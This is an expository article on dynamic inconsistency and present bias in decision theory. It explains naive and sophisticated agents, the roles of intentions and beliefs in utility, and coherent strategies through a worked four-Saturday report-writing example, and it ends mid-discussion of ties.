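# Coherent strategies, intentions and beliefs in dynamically inconsistent agents

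## Background: changing preferences and the selves of one decision maker

Dynamic inconsistency, or time inconsistency, is a conflict between one person's preferences at different times. A dynamically inconsistent person makes a plan and later wants to depart from it, despite having learned nothing new. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example. On February 1, someone can choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that most people given the same choice on April 1 would put the work off and do the eight. They base this on introspection rather than an experiment.

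In decision theory, a person should ordinarily choose the strategy that is best by her own preferences. If those preferences conflict over time, which strategy is best depends on when she judges it, and she also needs some view of what she will do later. Meder, Flesch and Peeters (2017), in *Naiveté and sophistication in dynamic inconsistency*, set out a general framework for such cases. They distinguish the decision maker from her temporal selves, and what those selves believe from what they intend. In their 2014 working paper of the same title, they also claim that naive decision makers, who do not foresee that their preferences will change, can form optimal strategies at each possible history, just as sophisticated ones can.

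### Trees, histories, strategies and selves

A decision tree is a diagram that starts at one point and splits wherever the decision maker makes a choice or chance intervenes. An action is an option she has at a point of choice. A history consists of all her earlier actions and the chance events that led to such a point. Only one path leads to each point in a tree, so each point identifies a single history. A future history is one she can still reach from her current point.

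A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every history from a given point on, including histories that the rule itself would avoid. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, describes it as a "complete contingent plan of action" and illustrates it with someone choosing a meal. The diner chooses between two restaurants and then, once inside, between pasta and fish. A strategy specifies which restaurant to enter and what to order at each one. Two options for each of these three choices make eight strategies, but there are only four possible dinners, because each strategy also includes an order at the restaurant the diner doesn't enter. That order matters because nobody can compare two restaurants without some view of what they would order at each.

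A self is the decision maker as she is at one history, with the preferences she has there. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that researchers have converged on treating the person at each point in time as a separate agent, who chooses her current behaviour to suit her current preferences while her future selves control her later behaviour. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already compared the situation to a family of brothers who share an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide the year's proceeds. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over, as everyone knows in advance. Each brother cares about the others but gives their welfare his own weights, so whoever is in charge has to consider that his successors may divide the proceeds differently. The selves are only a device for keeping track of preferences, and the theory does not require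 that a person really be several people.

Decision trees grow quickly, but many can be written compactly as Markov decision problems, which consist of states, actions, transition probabilities and payoffs. In each period the decision maker is in some state s and picks an available action a. The pair (s, a) determines her payoff for that period and the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how she reached s. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions so far, and many histories can end in the same state.

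Dynamic inconsistency enters a Markov problem through the decision maker's objective. In *Who Are I*, a survey of the mathematics, He and Zhou (2021) write J(t, x; **u**) for the value that a decision maker at time t, in state x, places on following strategy **u**. In a standard problem, she evaluates later payoffs by the same criterion whatever t and x are. If the criterion depends on t or x, two selves can disagree about whether the same remaining strategy is the best available.

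### What counts as inconsistency

Dynamic inconsistency, in these terms, means that a later self ranks the remaining options differently from an earlier self, though nothing unforeseen has happened. Strotz's original question was whether a person who chooses a consumption plan, and remains free to reconsider it, will follow it if all his expectations about his future desires and means prove right. He answered that in general the person will not.

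Without the proviso the definition would sweep in ordinary learning. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency*, an entry on a reference site about rationality, has the case of a smoker who on Tuesday thinks that smoking is worth the money and on Wednesday finds out that it causes lung cancer. Her verdict changes because her beliefs about the consequences have changed. A strategy can absorb this without any conflict between selves. On Tuesday she could already have adopted the rule "smoke, but stop if I learn that it is dangerous", and on Wednesday she carries it out. Her action is different and her strategy is the same. For a true inconsistency, Wednesday's self, having heard the news, would have to want something other than what Tuesday's self wanted for exactly that history. (If the news was something she could not have conceived of on Tuesday, her tree had no branch for it, and there is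 no earlier ranking to compare.)

The same entry describes a person who did not want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday. Perhaps she was still tired from Monday and felt better by Wednesday. This is not a conflict either, because swimming on Tuesday and swimming on Wednesday are different options, and selves disagree only when they rank the same options differently.

Strotz drew a finer distinction, using the example of the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. A person might give that date weight in his plans because it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. Or the weight might depend on how far off the date is, and then it changes as the day approaches. Only weighting by distance in time can bring his earlier and later selves into conflict. Strotz thought economists had commonly overlooked the distinction because theories that hold the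 present date fixed do not need it.

Risk, as well as time, can cause dynamic inconsistency. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews two bodies of work: one on preferences that change over time when everything is certain, and one on people who face risk and whose preferences violate expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Two criteria mentioned by He and Zhou can also produce inconsistency under risk. One is the mean-variance criterion, by which an investor trades off expected wealth against its variability. The other is probability weighting, by which a person acts on distorted versions of the true probabilities. The definition in terms of selves and histories covers all of these cases. Present bias is the easiest to work with because it doesn't require risk.

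### Why exponential discounting is consistent and present bias is not

To discount is to give a payoff less weight the later it comes. Write u_t for the utility that a person experiences in period t, and U_t for the value that self t places on the whole stream from t onwards. Exponential discounting is the economist's default:

U_t = u_t + δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …

The discount factor δ is at most 1, and each further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ. The later of two neighbouring dates therefore always has δ times the weight of the earlier one, whether the earlier one is today or ten years away. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who decides in 1956 how to divide his consumption between those two years will confirm the division a year later.

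He also proved that, in his setting, no other form of discounting has this property. His agent adds up utilities over time, each weighted by its distance from the present. Two selves will agree about every possible set of options only if the later self's weights are a constant positive multiple of the earlier self's, which leaves all rankings unchanged. Moving from one self to the next shifts the weight function along the time axis. This shift only rescales the weights if the function has the form kᵗ, which is exponential discounting.

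Strotz doubted that people are born this way. He supposed that most of us start out overvaluing near satisfactions relative to distant ones, and he pointed to the familiar resolution to start saving next month, after satisfying some current desires first. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simple formula with that feature. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture slides, credits it to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997:

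U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

The new parameter β is the present bias, a factor below 1 by which a self multiplies all future payoffs. At β = 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting. The formula's name comes from hyperbolic discounting, an older formula that psychologists had used to describe the preference for immediate gratification.

Reversals follow from a short calculation. Suppose a person can have a payoff X at date s or a larger payoff Y one period later, at s + 1. For any self before date s, both payoffs lie in the future, so β multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. She prefers to wait for Y if X < δY. For self s, however, X is immediate and escapes the factor β, while Y does not. She prefers X if X > βδY. The two selves disagree whenever

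βδY < X < δY.

If β = 1, the two ends of this range coincide and no X fits between them. Any β below 1 leaves a gap, and payoffs that fall in it produce a reversal. The same inequality holds for costs, but with the opposite preferences, so the earlier self wants to bear the smaller cost at s and self s wants to put it off. Even a fairly mild bias can cause delay. In the April example, with δ set to 1, someone who must give up seven hours today or eight hours in two weeks will delay if 7 > 8β, that is, if β is below 0.875.

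Every self compares two dates in the same way as long as both are in the future, and the selves disagree only once the earlier date becomes the present.

### Strotz's problem and three responses to it

Strotz's agent has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a fixed period. He first plans his consumption so that one more unit would be worth the same, after discounting, at every date. Later he solves the problem again for what remains. The remaining dates are now closer, so he weights them differently, and unless he discounts exponentially, the new plan will generally differ from the rest of the old one. If he reconsiders continuously, he follows each plan only for the instant in which he makes it, so he consumes at each moment what his newest plan sets for that moment.

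The agent's response depends first on whether he notices the conflict. If he does not, he keeps making the plan that looks best at the moment and keeps breaking it. Strotz called such an agent a spendthrift, and later writers call him naive.

An agent who recognises that his preferences will change may bind himself, which Strotz called precommitment. He can remove future options or arrange a penalty for his future self. Strotz took his epigraph from the passage of the *Odyssey* where the hero asks to have his bonds tightened if he begs for release. His everyday examples were insurance policies and Christmas clubs, savings schemes whose low returns make them hard to justify on other grounds. Strotz himself had his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. On his account, a rational person would want to precommit under certainty. He thought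 people do not do so more often because their future tastes and opportunities are uncertain, which makes it valuable to keep options open.

An agent who sees the conflict but cannot bind himself can still reject any plan he will not carry through and look for the best among those he will. Strotz called this consistent planning. The agent's future disobedience limits what he can achieve, just as his budget does. Later authors call an agent who plans this way sophisticated.

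Binding oneself changes the tree by taking actions away from later selves. Once the tree is fixed and includes any opportunities for binding as actions, naive and sophisticated agents differ only in foresight. A naive agent expects her later selves to carry out her present intentions, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts what they will do.

### A task with four dates

O'Donoghue and Rabin analyzed a task that a person must do exactly once. Two of their examples, both used here, have the same numbers. There are four dates, β is 1/2 and δ is 1, so each self gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later date.

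In the cost version, the person must write a report for work on one of four Saturdays and skip that evening's film to do it. The films get better each week. The report brings her a benefit v, which arrives later and is the same whenever she writes it. In the reward version, she has a coupon for one film, cannot afford another, and must decide when to use the coupon.

| Date | Film showing | Cost version: immediate cost of doing the task | Reward version: immediate reward from doing it |
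|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mediocre | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Good | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Great | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Best of all | 13 | 13 |

At each of the first three dates she can do the task or wait. She cannot commit in advance to a later date, and if she reaches date 4 with the task undone, she must do it then. A strategy is a list of four letters, Y for doing the task and N for waiting, and the last letter is always Y. Under (N, Y, Y, Y), for instance, she waits at date 1 and does the task at date 2. The strategy also has her do the task at date 3 if it is still undone, which cannot happen if she follows the strategy. As a Markov decision problem, the task has five states, "undone" at each of the four dates and "done", and every transition is certain. At any date she has a decision to make only if she has waited so far, so it is enough to number the selves by date.

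Sarver specifies how self t values doing the task at date τ. In the cost version, where c_τ is the cost at that date, the value is βv − c_τ if τ is the present date and βv − βc_τ if τ is later. Because βv appears in both expressions, it cancels when a self compares dates. Each self therefore looks for the lowest cost, counting today's cost in full and later costs at half. In the reward version, each self looks for the highest reward, counting today's reward in full and later rewards at half.

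In the cost version, self 1 prefers writing the report at date 2 to writing it at date 3. Both dates lie in her future, so she halves their costs, to 5/2 = 2.5 for date 2 and 8/2 = 4 for date 3. A week later, date 2 is the present. Self 2 feels the full cost of 5 if she writes the report now, against 8/2 = 4 if she leaves it for date 3, so she prefers date 3. Her preference has changed even though she has learned nothing new and the films are the ones self 1 expected. Self 1 cannot act at date 2, so when she considers waiting at date 1, she has to distinguish what she wants self 2 to do from what she can expect self 2 to do, since the two may differ.

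## How intentions and beliefs enter the utility calculation

Meder and colleagues built their framework to keep wishes and expectations like these apart, because they think the literature often mixes concepts that analysts should treat separately.

Earlier work on present bias partly supports them. O'Donoghue and Rabin pointed out in 1999 that George Akerlof had assumed that people are naive in a 1991 paper, while David Laibson and Carolyn Fischer had assumed that people are sophisticated in several papers later that decade. Each paper stated its assumption about foresight, but none argued that it was correct. This makes it hard to tell which predictions come from present bias and which come from the assumption about foresight.

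### Selves, intentions and beliefs

Each self exists at only one history, while the decision maker passes through the histories one after another. "Naive" and "sophisticated" describe the decision maker because they concern how one self's beliefs relate to what other selves do. Meder and colleagues use the words this way when they introduce a hybrid decision maker, who is naive at some times and sophisticated at others.

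Let i_h(h′) be the action that the self at history h wants at a later history h′, and let b_h(h′) be the action she expects there. Both i_h and b_h are defined for every future history. In the film example, i_1(2) = Y, because self 1 wants the report done at date 2. At her own history, a self chooses the action i_h(h), so she needs no forecast.

For later histories, i_h is the plan she would impose if she could dictate everything that happens after her. She may know perfectly well that she can't. (Some philosophers would call such a plan a wish, on the ground that nobody can intend what she expects not to happen.)

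The decision maker's actual behaviour takes one action from each self. Call her actual strategy σ. Then

σ(h′) = i_{h′}(h′),

which means that the self at h′ settles what happens at h′, whatever earlier selves wanted. The two standard types are now easy to define:

- A naive decision maker has b_h(h′) = i_h(h′) at every future history. Each self expects what she wants.
- A sophisticated decision maker has b_h(h′) = σ(h′) at every future history. Each self expects what will happen.

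Someone without present bias meets both conditions. Her later selves want what her earlier selves wanted, so, ties aside, i_h, b_h and σ agree, and the word "plan" can cover all three. This may be why economists took so long to distinguish them.

### From an action to its value

The self at h controls only her present action, a. To find out what a is worth to her, she first works out which histories it could lead to and how likely each one is. At each of those histories she looks up b_h, the action she expects there, and follows it to the next set of histories. She goes on until the tree ends. This gives her a collection of complete paths, each with a probability. She values every path by her own preferences and averages:

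U_h(a, b_h) = Σ_z P(z | h, a, b_h) · u_h(z)

z is a complete path from h onwards, P is its probability given her action and beliefs, and u_h(z) is the value the self at h places on it. For a present-biased self, u_h(z) is the quasi-hyperbolic sum along that path. She picks the action with the highest U_h.

A sophisticated self uses her later selves' preferences only to predict what they will do, so those preferences affect P but not u_h. She values the predicted path by her own weights. For example, self 1 assigns a disutility of 2.5 to writing the report at date 2, even if she knows that self 2 will assign it 5.

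She could also run through the same steps with i_h in place of b_h. The result, U_h(a, i_h), is the value of a if every later self obeyed her, so it may be the value of a future she won't get. And because i_h is the best plan for the future by her own standards, the future she actually gets can never beat it:

U_h(a, i_h) ≥ U_h(a, σ)

A naive self chooses by the left-hand side and a sophisticated self by the right-hand side.

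### The choice at date 2

Suppose self 2 has not yet written the report. Writing it now lowers her utility by 5, whatever she believes, because no later self is involved.

If self 2 waits, self 3 will face the same task. Self 2 would like self 3 to write the report, because that costs self 2 only 8/2 = 4, while leaving it until date 4 costs her 13/2 = 6.5. Her intention for date 3 is therefore i_2(3) = Y. If she counts on this intention, waiting costs 4, which is less than 5, and she goes to the film.

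But for self 3 the great film is tonight and counts in full, at 8, while the best film is a week away and counts as 13/2 = 6.5. She will therefore put off the report, so σ(3) = N. If self 2 expects this, waiting means writing the report at date 4, a loss of 6.5 to her. Since that is more than the loss of 5 from writing now, she writes the report now.

The figure 6.5 appears twice in this reasoning. Self 3 compares it with 8 to make her decision, and Self 2 compares it with 5 to make hers. The figure is the same for both only because quasi-hyperbolic discounting applies β once, however far away the cost is, and δ is 1 here.

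In the reward version, self 2 decides when to use her film coupon, and the figures 4 and 6.5 swap roles. Self 2 would like to save the coupon for the last film, which is worth 13/2 = 6.5 to her. But self 3 prefers 8 now to 6.5 later, so she would use it on the great film, which is worth only 8/2 = 4 to self 2.

| Self 2's comparison | Acting now | Waiting, if self 3 obeys her | Waiting, given what self 3 will do | Naive choice | Sophisticated choice |
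|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost version (lower is better) | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | Wait | Act |
| Reward version (higher is better) | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | Wait | Act |

The sophisticated self acts and the naive self waits in both versions. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the sophistication effect, and it holds whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. Acting now finishes the task, so its value is the same for both types. Waiting leaves the task to later selves, and by the inequality above, predicting what they will actually do, instead of assuming they will follow current intentions, never makes waiting look better. A sophisticated person therefore never does the task later than a naive person with the same preferences.

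In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), naive and sophisticated agents have the same preferences. Both minimise a weighted sum of costs that counts the present self's costs b times as heavily as later ones (b = 2 in the film example). However, only the sophisticated agent is realistic about how her present behaviour affects the later costs.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) expresses Strotz's consistent planning as a constraint added to the naive agent's problem, requiring the later actions in her plan to be the ones her later selves will take. The agent must decide when to stop, and she has to stop at the final date if she has not stopped earlier. The constraint makes no difference one date before the end, because she has only one real decision left, but it can make a difference two dates before the end.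 This is why both types of self 3 wait in the cost version, and why date 2 is the last date at which foresight changes the decision maker's action.

Different beliefs do not always lead to different behaviour. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* gives an example in which someone chooses between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks, and can reconsider next week. Both β and δ are 0.95. Today the $100 is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 = 90.25 and the $110 is worth 0.95 × 0.95² × 110, or about 94.3, so today's self wants the $110. Next week the $100 will be worth 100 and the $110 about 99.3, so next week's self will take the $100. A naive person expects to receive $110 and a sophisticated one expects $100, but both get $100. Beliefs affect a choice only when the available actions lead to different futures, and here neither person can change the outcome today because today's choice is not binding.

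### Why the utility function stays the same

In the formula for U_h, the belief b_h affects only the probabilities of paths, and the value u_h(z) depends only on the path z. A self with a wrong belief therefore assigns the wrong probabilities to paths, but the belief doesn't change how much she values each path. For example, someone who misses her train because she misread the timetable wanted to catch it as much as she would have if she had read the timetable correctly.

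In the cost version, a naive self 2 thinks waiting will cost her 4, but by her own weights it costs her 6.5. She could have written the report for 5, so her error leaves her 1.5 worse off. This comparison makes sense only because all three figures use the same utility function, u_2. If the false belief had also changed her utility function, there would be no fixed standard for saying she had lost anything.

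An unfulfilled intention does not change the utility function either. A sophisticated self 2 writes the report at date 2, although she would have preferred to do it at date 3. In this model, not getting her way lowers her utility only by the difference between the two outcomes. That difference is also what control over self 3 would be worth to her. If she could force self 3 to write the report, she would wait, and her cost would fall from 5 to 4, so she would accept an immediate cost of up to 1 for a device that bound self 3. A naive self 2 would accept no cost for the same device, because she already expects to get the report done at a cost of 4. As O'Donoghue and Rabin put it, a naive person never worries that tomorrow's self might choose an option she dislikes today.

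The separation is also useful to researchers who build computer models of such agents. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) is about inferring people's preferences from their choices. A program can model either a naive or a sophisticated agent with the same payoffs by changing only the delay from which the simulated future self views a payoff. For a sophisticated agent, the program resets that delay to zero when the future self comes to choose, and so computes what she will do. For a naive agent, it keeps counting the delay from today, and so computes what today's self wants her to do.

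The formula requires beliefs about actions, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin define their types by what people believe about their future preferences. Beliefs about preferences usually lead to beliefs about actions, but someone can predict his actions correctly while misunderstanding his preferences. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models a person who stubbornly underestimates his undesirable motives and blames the resulting behaviour on other considerations. In many stable situations he eventually predicts his behaviour well, which the paper calls "apparent sophistication", but he still acts in a more present-biased way than a truly sophisticated person would. So the condition b_h = σ guarantees a sophisticated choice only if the person also understands her own payoffs. Everyone in the film example does, but someone who explains his behaviour wrongly may not.

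### When beliefs themselves feel good or bad

So far a self has cared only about what happens. But people dread an operation and look forward to a holiday, and these feelings depend on what they expect, whether or not it comes about. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to include such anticipatory feelings. To allow for them, the belief has to appear a second time in the formula, inside the utility function:

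U_h(a, b_h) = Σ_z P(z | h, a, b_h) · u_h(z, b_h)

Suppose that if self 2 waits, she spends the evening dreading the report, and that the disutility of this dread is one tenth of the disutility she expects to bear later. (To keep the arithmetic short, only date 2 brings dread.) A naive self 2 expects to write the report at date 3, so her dread is 0.8 and she puts the total disutility of waiting at 0.8 + 4 = 4.8. This is still below 5, so she waits. Self 3 also waits, so the true total for self 2 is 0.8 + 6.5 = 7.3. If she had waited while correctly expecting to write the report at date 4, her dread would have been 1.3 and the total 7.8.

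She writes the report on the same date in both cases and misses the same film, but her utility differs by 0.5 because her beliefs differ. Under the original formula, her utility would be the same in both cases. The false belief spares her some dread, but it also leads her to wait, so she loses 7.3 units of utility when she could have finished with a loss of 5.

Caplin and Leahy also showed that anticipatory feelings can make preferences dynamically inconsistent. Dread that is still to come counts in a decision, but it is over by the time the dreaded event arrives, so a self who chooses then has no reason to take it into account.

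### When breaking a plan hurts

An earlier self's intention can affect utility too. Many people feel bad about breaking a resolution, even one that nobody else knows about. Write i_g for the plan that an earlier self made at history g. The utility of the self at h then depends on the path and on that plan:

U_h(a, b_h; i_g) = Σ_z P(z | h, a, b_h) · u_h(z, i_g)

In the cost version without the dread, suppose that a self feels an immediate cost of 2 whenever she departs from the plan she inherited. One possible plan is to write the report at date 2, or at date 3 if it is still undone. Another is to wait at date 2 and write it at date 3.

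Under either plan, self 3 is supposed to write the report if it is still undone. Writing costs her 8. Waiting costs 6.5 + 2 = 8.5, where the 2 is for breaking the plan, so she writes. Self 2 can therefore rely on her. If self 2 has inherited the plan to write at date 2, writing costs 5 and waiting costs 4 + 2 = 6, so she writes. If she has inherited the plan to wait, waiting costs 4 and writing costs 5 + 2 = 7, so she waits.

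Each plan is self-fulfilling. Botond Kőszegi calls this a personal equilibrium, in which a person expects to act in a certain way and, given that expectation, acting that way is best for her. If breaking a plan carried no penalty, the only outcome consistent with correct beliefs from date 2 on would be that self 2 writes the report at once. The penalty makes a second outcome possible, and the selves disagree about which is better. Self 1 prefers the plan for date 2, which gives her a disutility of 2.5 rather than 4, while self 2 would rather have inherited the plan for date 3.

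The description of the state must now also include what she had planned. Knowing that the report is undone at date 2 is no longer enough, because writing it then lowers her utility by 5 under one plan and by 7 under the other.

*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) gives a general game-theoretic treatment of utility that depends on intentions. It starts from Bayesian games, which model interaction between players who are uncertain about facts that affect their payoffs. Each player has a type, which encodes her characteristics and beliefs. In a standard Bayesian game, those beliefs concern the world and the other players' types, but not the strategies they will follow. Such a game cannot represent a player who wants to surprise her opponent, because surprise means doing something the opponent did not expect.

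The model gives every player two strategies, an intended one and an actual one. A player's type determines her intended strategy, which others can have beliefs about, but she remains free to choose a different actual strategy. For example, a person may intend to exercise and then not do it. The utility function takes the actual strategies, the state of the world and everyone's intentions as separate inputs, so a player can care about how her actions compare with what she or others intended.

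One example is the bravery game, from earlier work by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti. A man chooses between a bold and a timid action. He prefers to be timid unless he thinks his friend expects him to be bold, because he does not want to disappoint her. Let q be the probability he thinks she assigns to his intending to be bold. Boldness is worth 2 − q to him and timidity is worth 3(1 − q), so he prefers to be bold when q is above 1/2. Both intentions are stable if she knows what he intends. If he intends to be timid, q is 0, so timidity is worth 3 and boldness 2. If he intends to be bold, q is 1, so boldness is worth 1 and timidity 0.

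In an equilibrium, as Bjorndahl and colleagues define it, every player does what she intended and no player would gain by doing something else. Intended and actual strategies therefore always coincide in equilibrium, but the distinction still matters because when we test whether a player would gain, we change her action and hold her intention fixed. In the bravery game, a man who intends to be bold compares boldness with timidity while his friend still expects boldness. If her expectation changed along with his action, he would be comparing 1 for boldness with 3 for timidity, and the bold equilibrium would disappear. Similarly, in the film example, the inherited plan stays fixed while self 2 considers departing from it, which is why departing hurts.

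Some games of this kind have no equilibrium. If a player's only aim is to surprise an opponent who always knows her intentions, she will always do better by doing something other than what she intends. Bjorndahl and colleagues give an example that has no equilibrium even with randomised strategies. A person who values spontaneity might have the same problem with herself, since following a plan she expects to follow is not spontaneous.

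Requiring players to do what they intended also rules out naive agents. Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna (2019), in *Epistemic Game Theory without Types Structures*, list rational planning and consistency between plan and behaviour as separate conditions of rationality, and a naive agent can meet the first but not the second. Suppose that breaking a plan costs 1 instead of 2, and that a naive self 2 has inherited the plan to wait and write the report at date 3. She waits, expecting a total cost of 4. Self 3 then compares 8 for writing with 6.5 + 1 = 7.5 for waiting, and she waits too. The decision maker misses the best film and feels bad about the broken plan, so the true cost to self 2 is (13 + 1)/2 = 7. If a dislike of breaking plans is too weak to change what self 3 does, it only adds to the cost of self 2's mistake.

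## Coherent strategies and why one action per future history is enough

Self 1 can wonder what her later selves will plan as well as what they will do. Self 2 will have a plan for dates 2, 3 and 4, self 3 will have one for dates 3 and 4, and self 4 will have one for date 4. Together with self 1's own plan for all four dates, these plans have 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 entries, whereas a strategy for the same task has only four.

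For T dates, the full description has T(T + 1)/2 entries and a strategy has T. For a task that could be done on any day of the year, that means 66,795 entries for 365 decisions. Even the full description omits some beliefs, such as what self 1 thinks self 2 will expect self 3 to plan. A strategy doesn't have to specify all of this, because the extra entries either repeat one another or make no difference to what anyone does. If it did, the claim by Meder and colleagues that both types can form optimal strategies would be much harder to believe.

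### What makes a strategy coherent

A coherent strategy is a strategy that one self holds and that gives a single action to each future history. (This definition is a reconstruction, based on the distinctions that Meder and colleagues draw between selves, intentions and beliefs.) Like any strategy, it also includes her present action. For the self at h it is the list s_h, where

s_h(h) = i_h(h), and s_h(h′) = b_h(h′) at every future history h′.

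In words, the list consists of what she does now and what she expects afterwards.

A self could fail to have a coherent strategy by expecting two different actions at the same history. Suppose self 1 puts the cost of waiting at 2.5 because she expects self 2 to write the report, but also looks forward to the good film at date 2 because she expects self 2 to leave the report for later. No path through the tree contains both actions.

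Specifying a single action per history prevents this mistake, and it is all that the formula for U_h requires. The formula does not include what a later self would like to happen at some other history.

### How ten entries become four

The table shows the ten plans in the cost version as self 1 sees them. Y again stands for writing the report and N for waiting.

| Whose plan | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 |
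|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | N | Y | Y | Y |
| Self 2 | | Y | Y | Y |
| Self 3 | | | Y if self 1 is naive, N if she is sophisticated | Y |
| Self 4 | | | | Y |

If self 1 is naive, every column contains one letter repeated. She thinks her later selves will rank the remaining options as she does now, so she fills in self 3's row with the plan that is best from date 3 on by her own ranking. The end of her own plan must also be best by that ranking, since otherwise she would have chosen a better one. Ties aside, self 3's row therefore matches the end of her plan, and the ten entries reduce to four, (N, Y, Y, Y).

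This argument assumes that improving one branch of a plan improves the whole plan, which is true when a person averages over branches, as expected utility theory requires. The assumption can fail for the mean-variance investor mentioned earlier, because variance depends on how the branches differ. Her best overall plan may include an action that looks poor when she considers its branch alone. A naive investor still has a coherent strategy as long as she expects her later selves to carry out her plan.

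A sophisticated self 1 sees that the entries in the date 3 column disagree. Selves 1 and 2 want the report written at date 3 if it is still undone, but self 3 will wait. Only self 3 can act at date 3, so the other two entries have no effect. Self 1 can therefore keep only the bottom entry in each column, which belongs to the self who acts at that date. That leaves (N, Y, N, Y).

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* makes the same selection in its notation. It gives each action two labels, one for the self who determined it and one for the date and state where it applies. The constraints on a sophisticated agent's plan contain only actions whose two labels match.

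Self 1 does use self 2's preferences to predict what self 2 will do. But the prediction depends on self 2's weights and self 3's action, and self 2's wish that self 3 would write the report doesn't appear in it. (If self 2 mistook that wish for a forecast, self 1 would have to reproduce the mistake to predict her. The prediction would still be a single action at date 2.)

Self 2's expectations about what self 3 will do don't add entries either. If all the selves are sophisticated, selves 1 and 2 both predict self 3's action correctly, so they expect the same thing. All the selves can therefore use one list, each reading it from her own date onwards.

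The naive and sophisticated lists differ by one letter, and self 1 waits in both. Both also have Y at date 2. A naive self 1 expects self 2 to write the report because that is what self 1 wants, whereas a sophisticated self 1 expects it because self 2 won't want to leave the report to a later self who would put it off again.

A person may respect a wish she had earlier. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) considers selves who cooperate, either by committing themselves to rule out certain decisions or by obeying, perhaps only up to a point, what earlier selves recommend. It is hard to explain why they should cooperate, though successive selves do share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. If self 3 obeyed her predecessors, the entry for date 3 would change from N to Y, but it would still be one action that she chose herself. Cooperation does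 disrupt the usual method of finding that action, because a cooperative self's choice depends on what earlier selves recommended, and nobody can work that out from the remaining part of the tree alone.

### Coherence without agreement between selves

Self 1 can check whether her strategy is coherent without knowing anything about her actual future. She only has to see whether it assigns two actions to the same history. Time consistency is a stronger requirement, because a time-consistent strategy is one that every later self will carry out.

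The naive strategy (N, Y, Y, Y) is coherent, but it is not time-consistent, because self 2 will wait at date 2. Each later self of a naive agent also forms a coherent strategy, and the agent takes only the first action of each strategy. In the cost version the result is (N, N, N, Y), a strategy that neither self 1 nor self 2 held.

A naive agent, a sophisticated agent and an agent who binds herself can all hold coherent strategies at every date. *Me, myself and I* (2020), a mathematical treatment of time-inconsistent control, calls only the sophisticated agent's strategy time-consistent in general. The agent who binds herself also carries out her strategy, but her later selves might have chosen differently if she had let them.

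A sophisticated agent considers only plans that she will carry through, so for her coherence and time consistency go together. Rabinowicz (1995) tests whether a plan is of this kind by checking that, once she has begun it, backward induction supports it at every later choice.

Battigalli and colleagues, whose definition of rationality covers games with several players, also require belief hierarchies to be coherent. A belief hierarchy consists of a player's beliefs about what will happen, her beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on, and it is coherent if these levels are consistent with each other. A naive agent's belief hierarchy can be coherent even if she is wrong about what she will do.

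*Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) defines dynamic consistency jointly for preferences and strategies. It requires tastes to be consistent and beliefs to be consistent given the strategy. A present-biased person's tastes are inconsistent whatever strategy she adopts. But each of her selves has only one set of tastes, so we can still ask whether that self's own strategy is coherent.

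### Actions at histories the strategy avoids

A sophisticated agent who follows (N, Y, N, Y) writes the report at date 2. Her strategy also specifies that she would wait at date 3 if the report were still undone, although she will never reach that situation. If a strategy were only a plan of action, the first two letters, "wait, then write", would be enough. People do not usually plan what they will do after failing to follow their own plan.

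Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" does not fit how game theorists use the term, and that this often causes confusion. He preferred to say that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal.

On this reading, self 2 chooses Y at date 2 partly because it expects N at date 3. If it expected Y at date 3, it would leave the report to self 3. The shortened plan "wait, then write" describes the same behaviour but leaves out the expectation that justifies writing at date 2.

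The diner's order at the restaurant she does not enter is an expectation of the same kind.

These expectations are somewhat strange, because they concern a person who has already departed from the strategy. If self 3 finds the report undone, she knows that self 2 did not follow the strategy, and she might wonder whether the rest of it is reliable. This makes no difference in the film example, because self 3 compares 8 with 6.5 however she got there, and self 4 has to write. But if the agent were unsure how strong her present bias is, an unexpected delay could be evidence about it. She would then need a strategy that took the delay into account, which is possible because a history includes past actions.

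An observer cannot recover the extra letters by watching the agent act. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) calls the choices that occur in equilibrium "on-path" data and contrasts them with a full contingent strategy. Someone who watched only this sophisticated agent would see her wait and then write, but would learn nothing directly about date 3.

### Ties and randomisation

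A self who is indifferent between two actions has no single best action. In the cost version, suppose the film at date 4 is worth 16 instead of 13. Self 3 gives up 8 if she writes the report at date 3. If she waits, she gives up 16 at date 4, which she counts as 16/2 = 8. She is therefore indifferent between writing and waiting, but her earlier selves care which she does.

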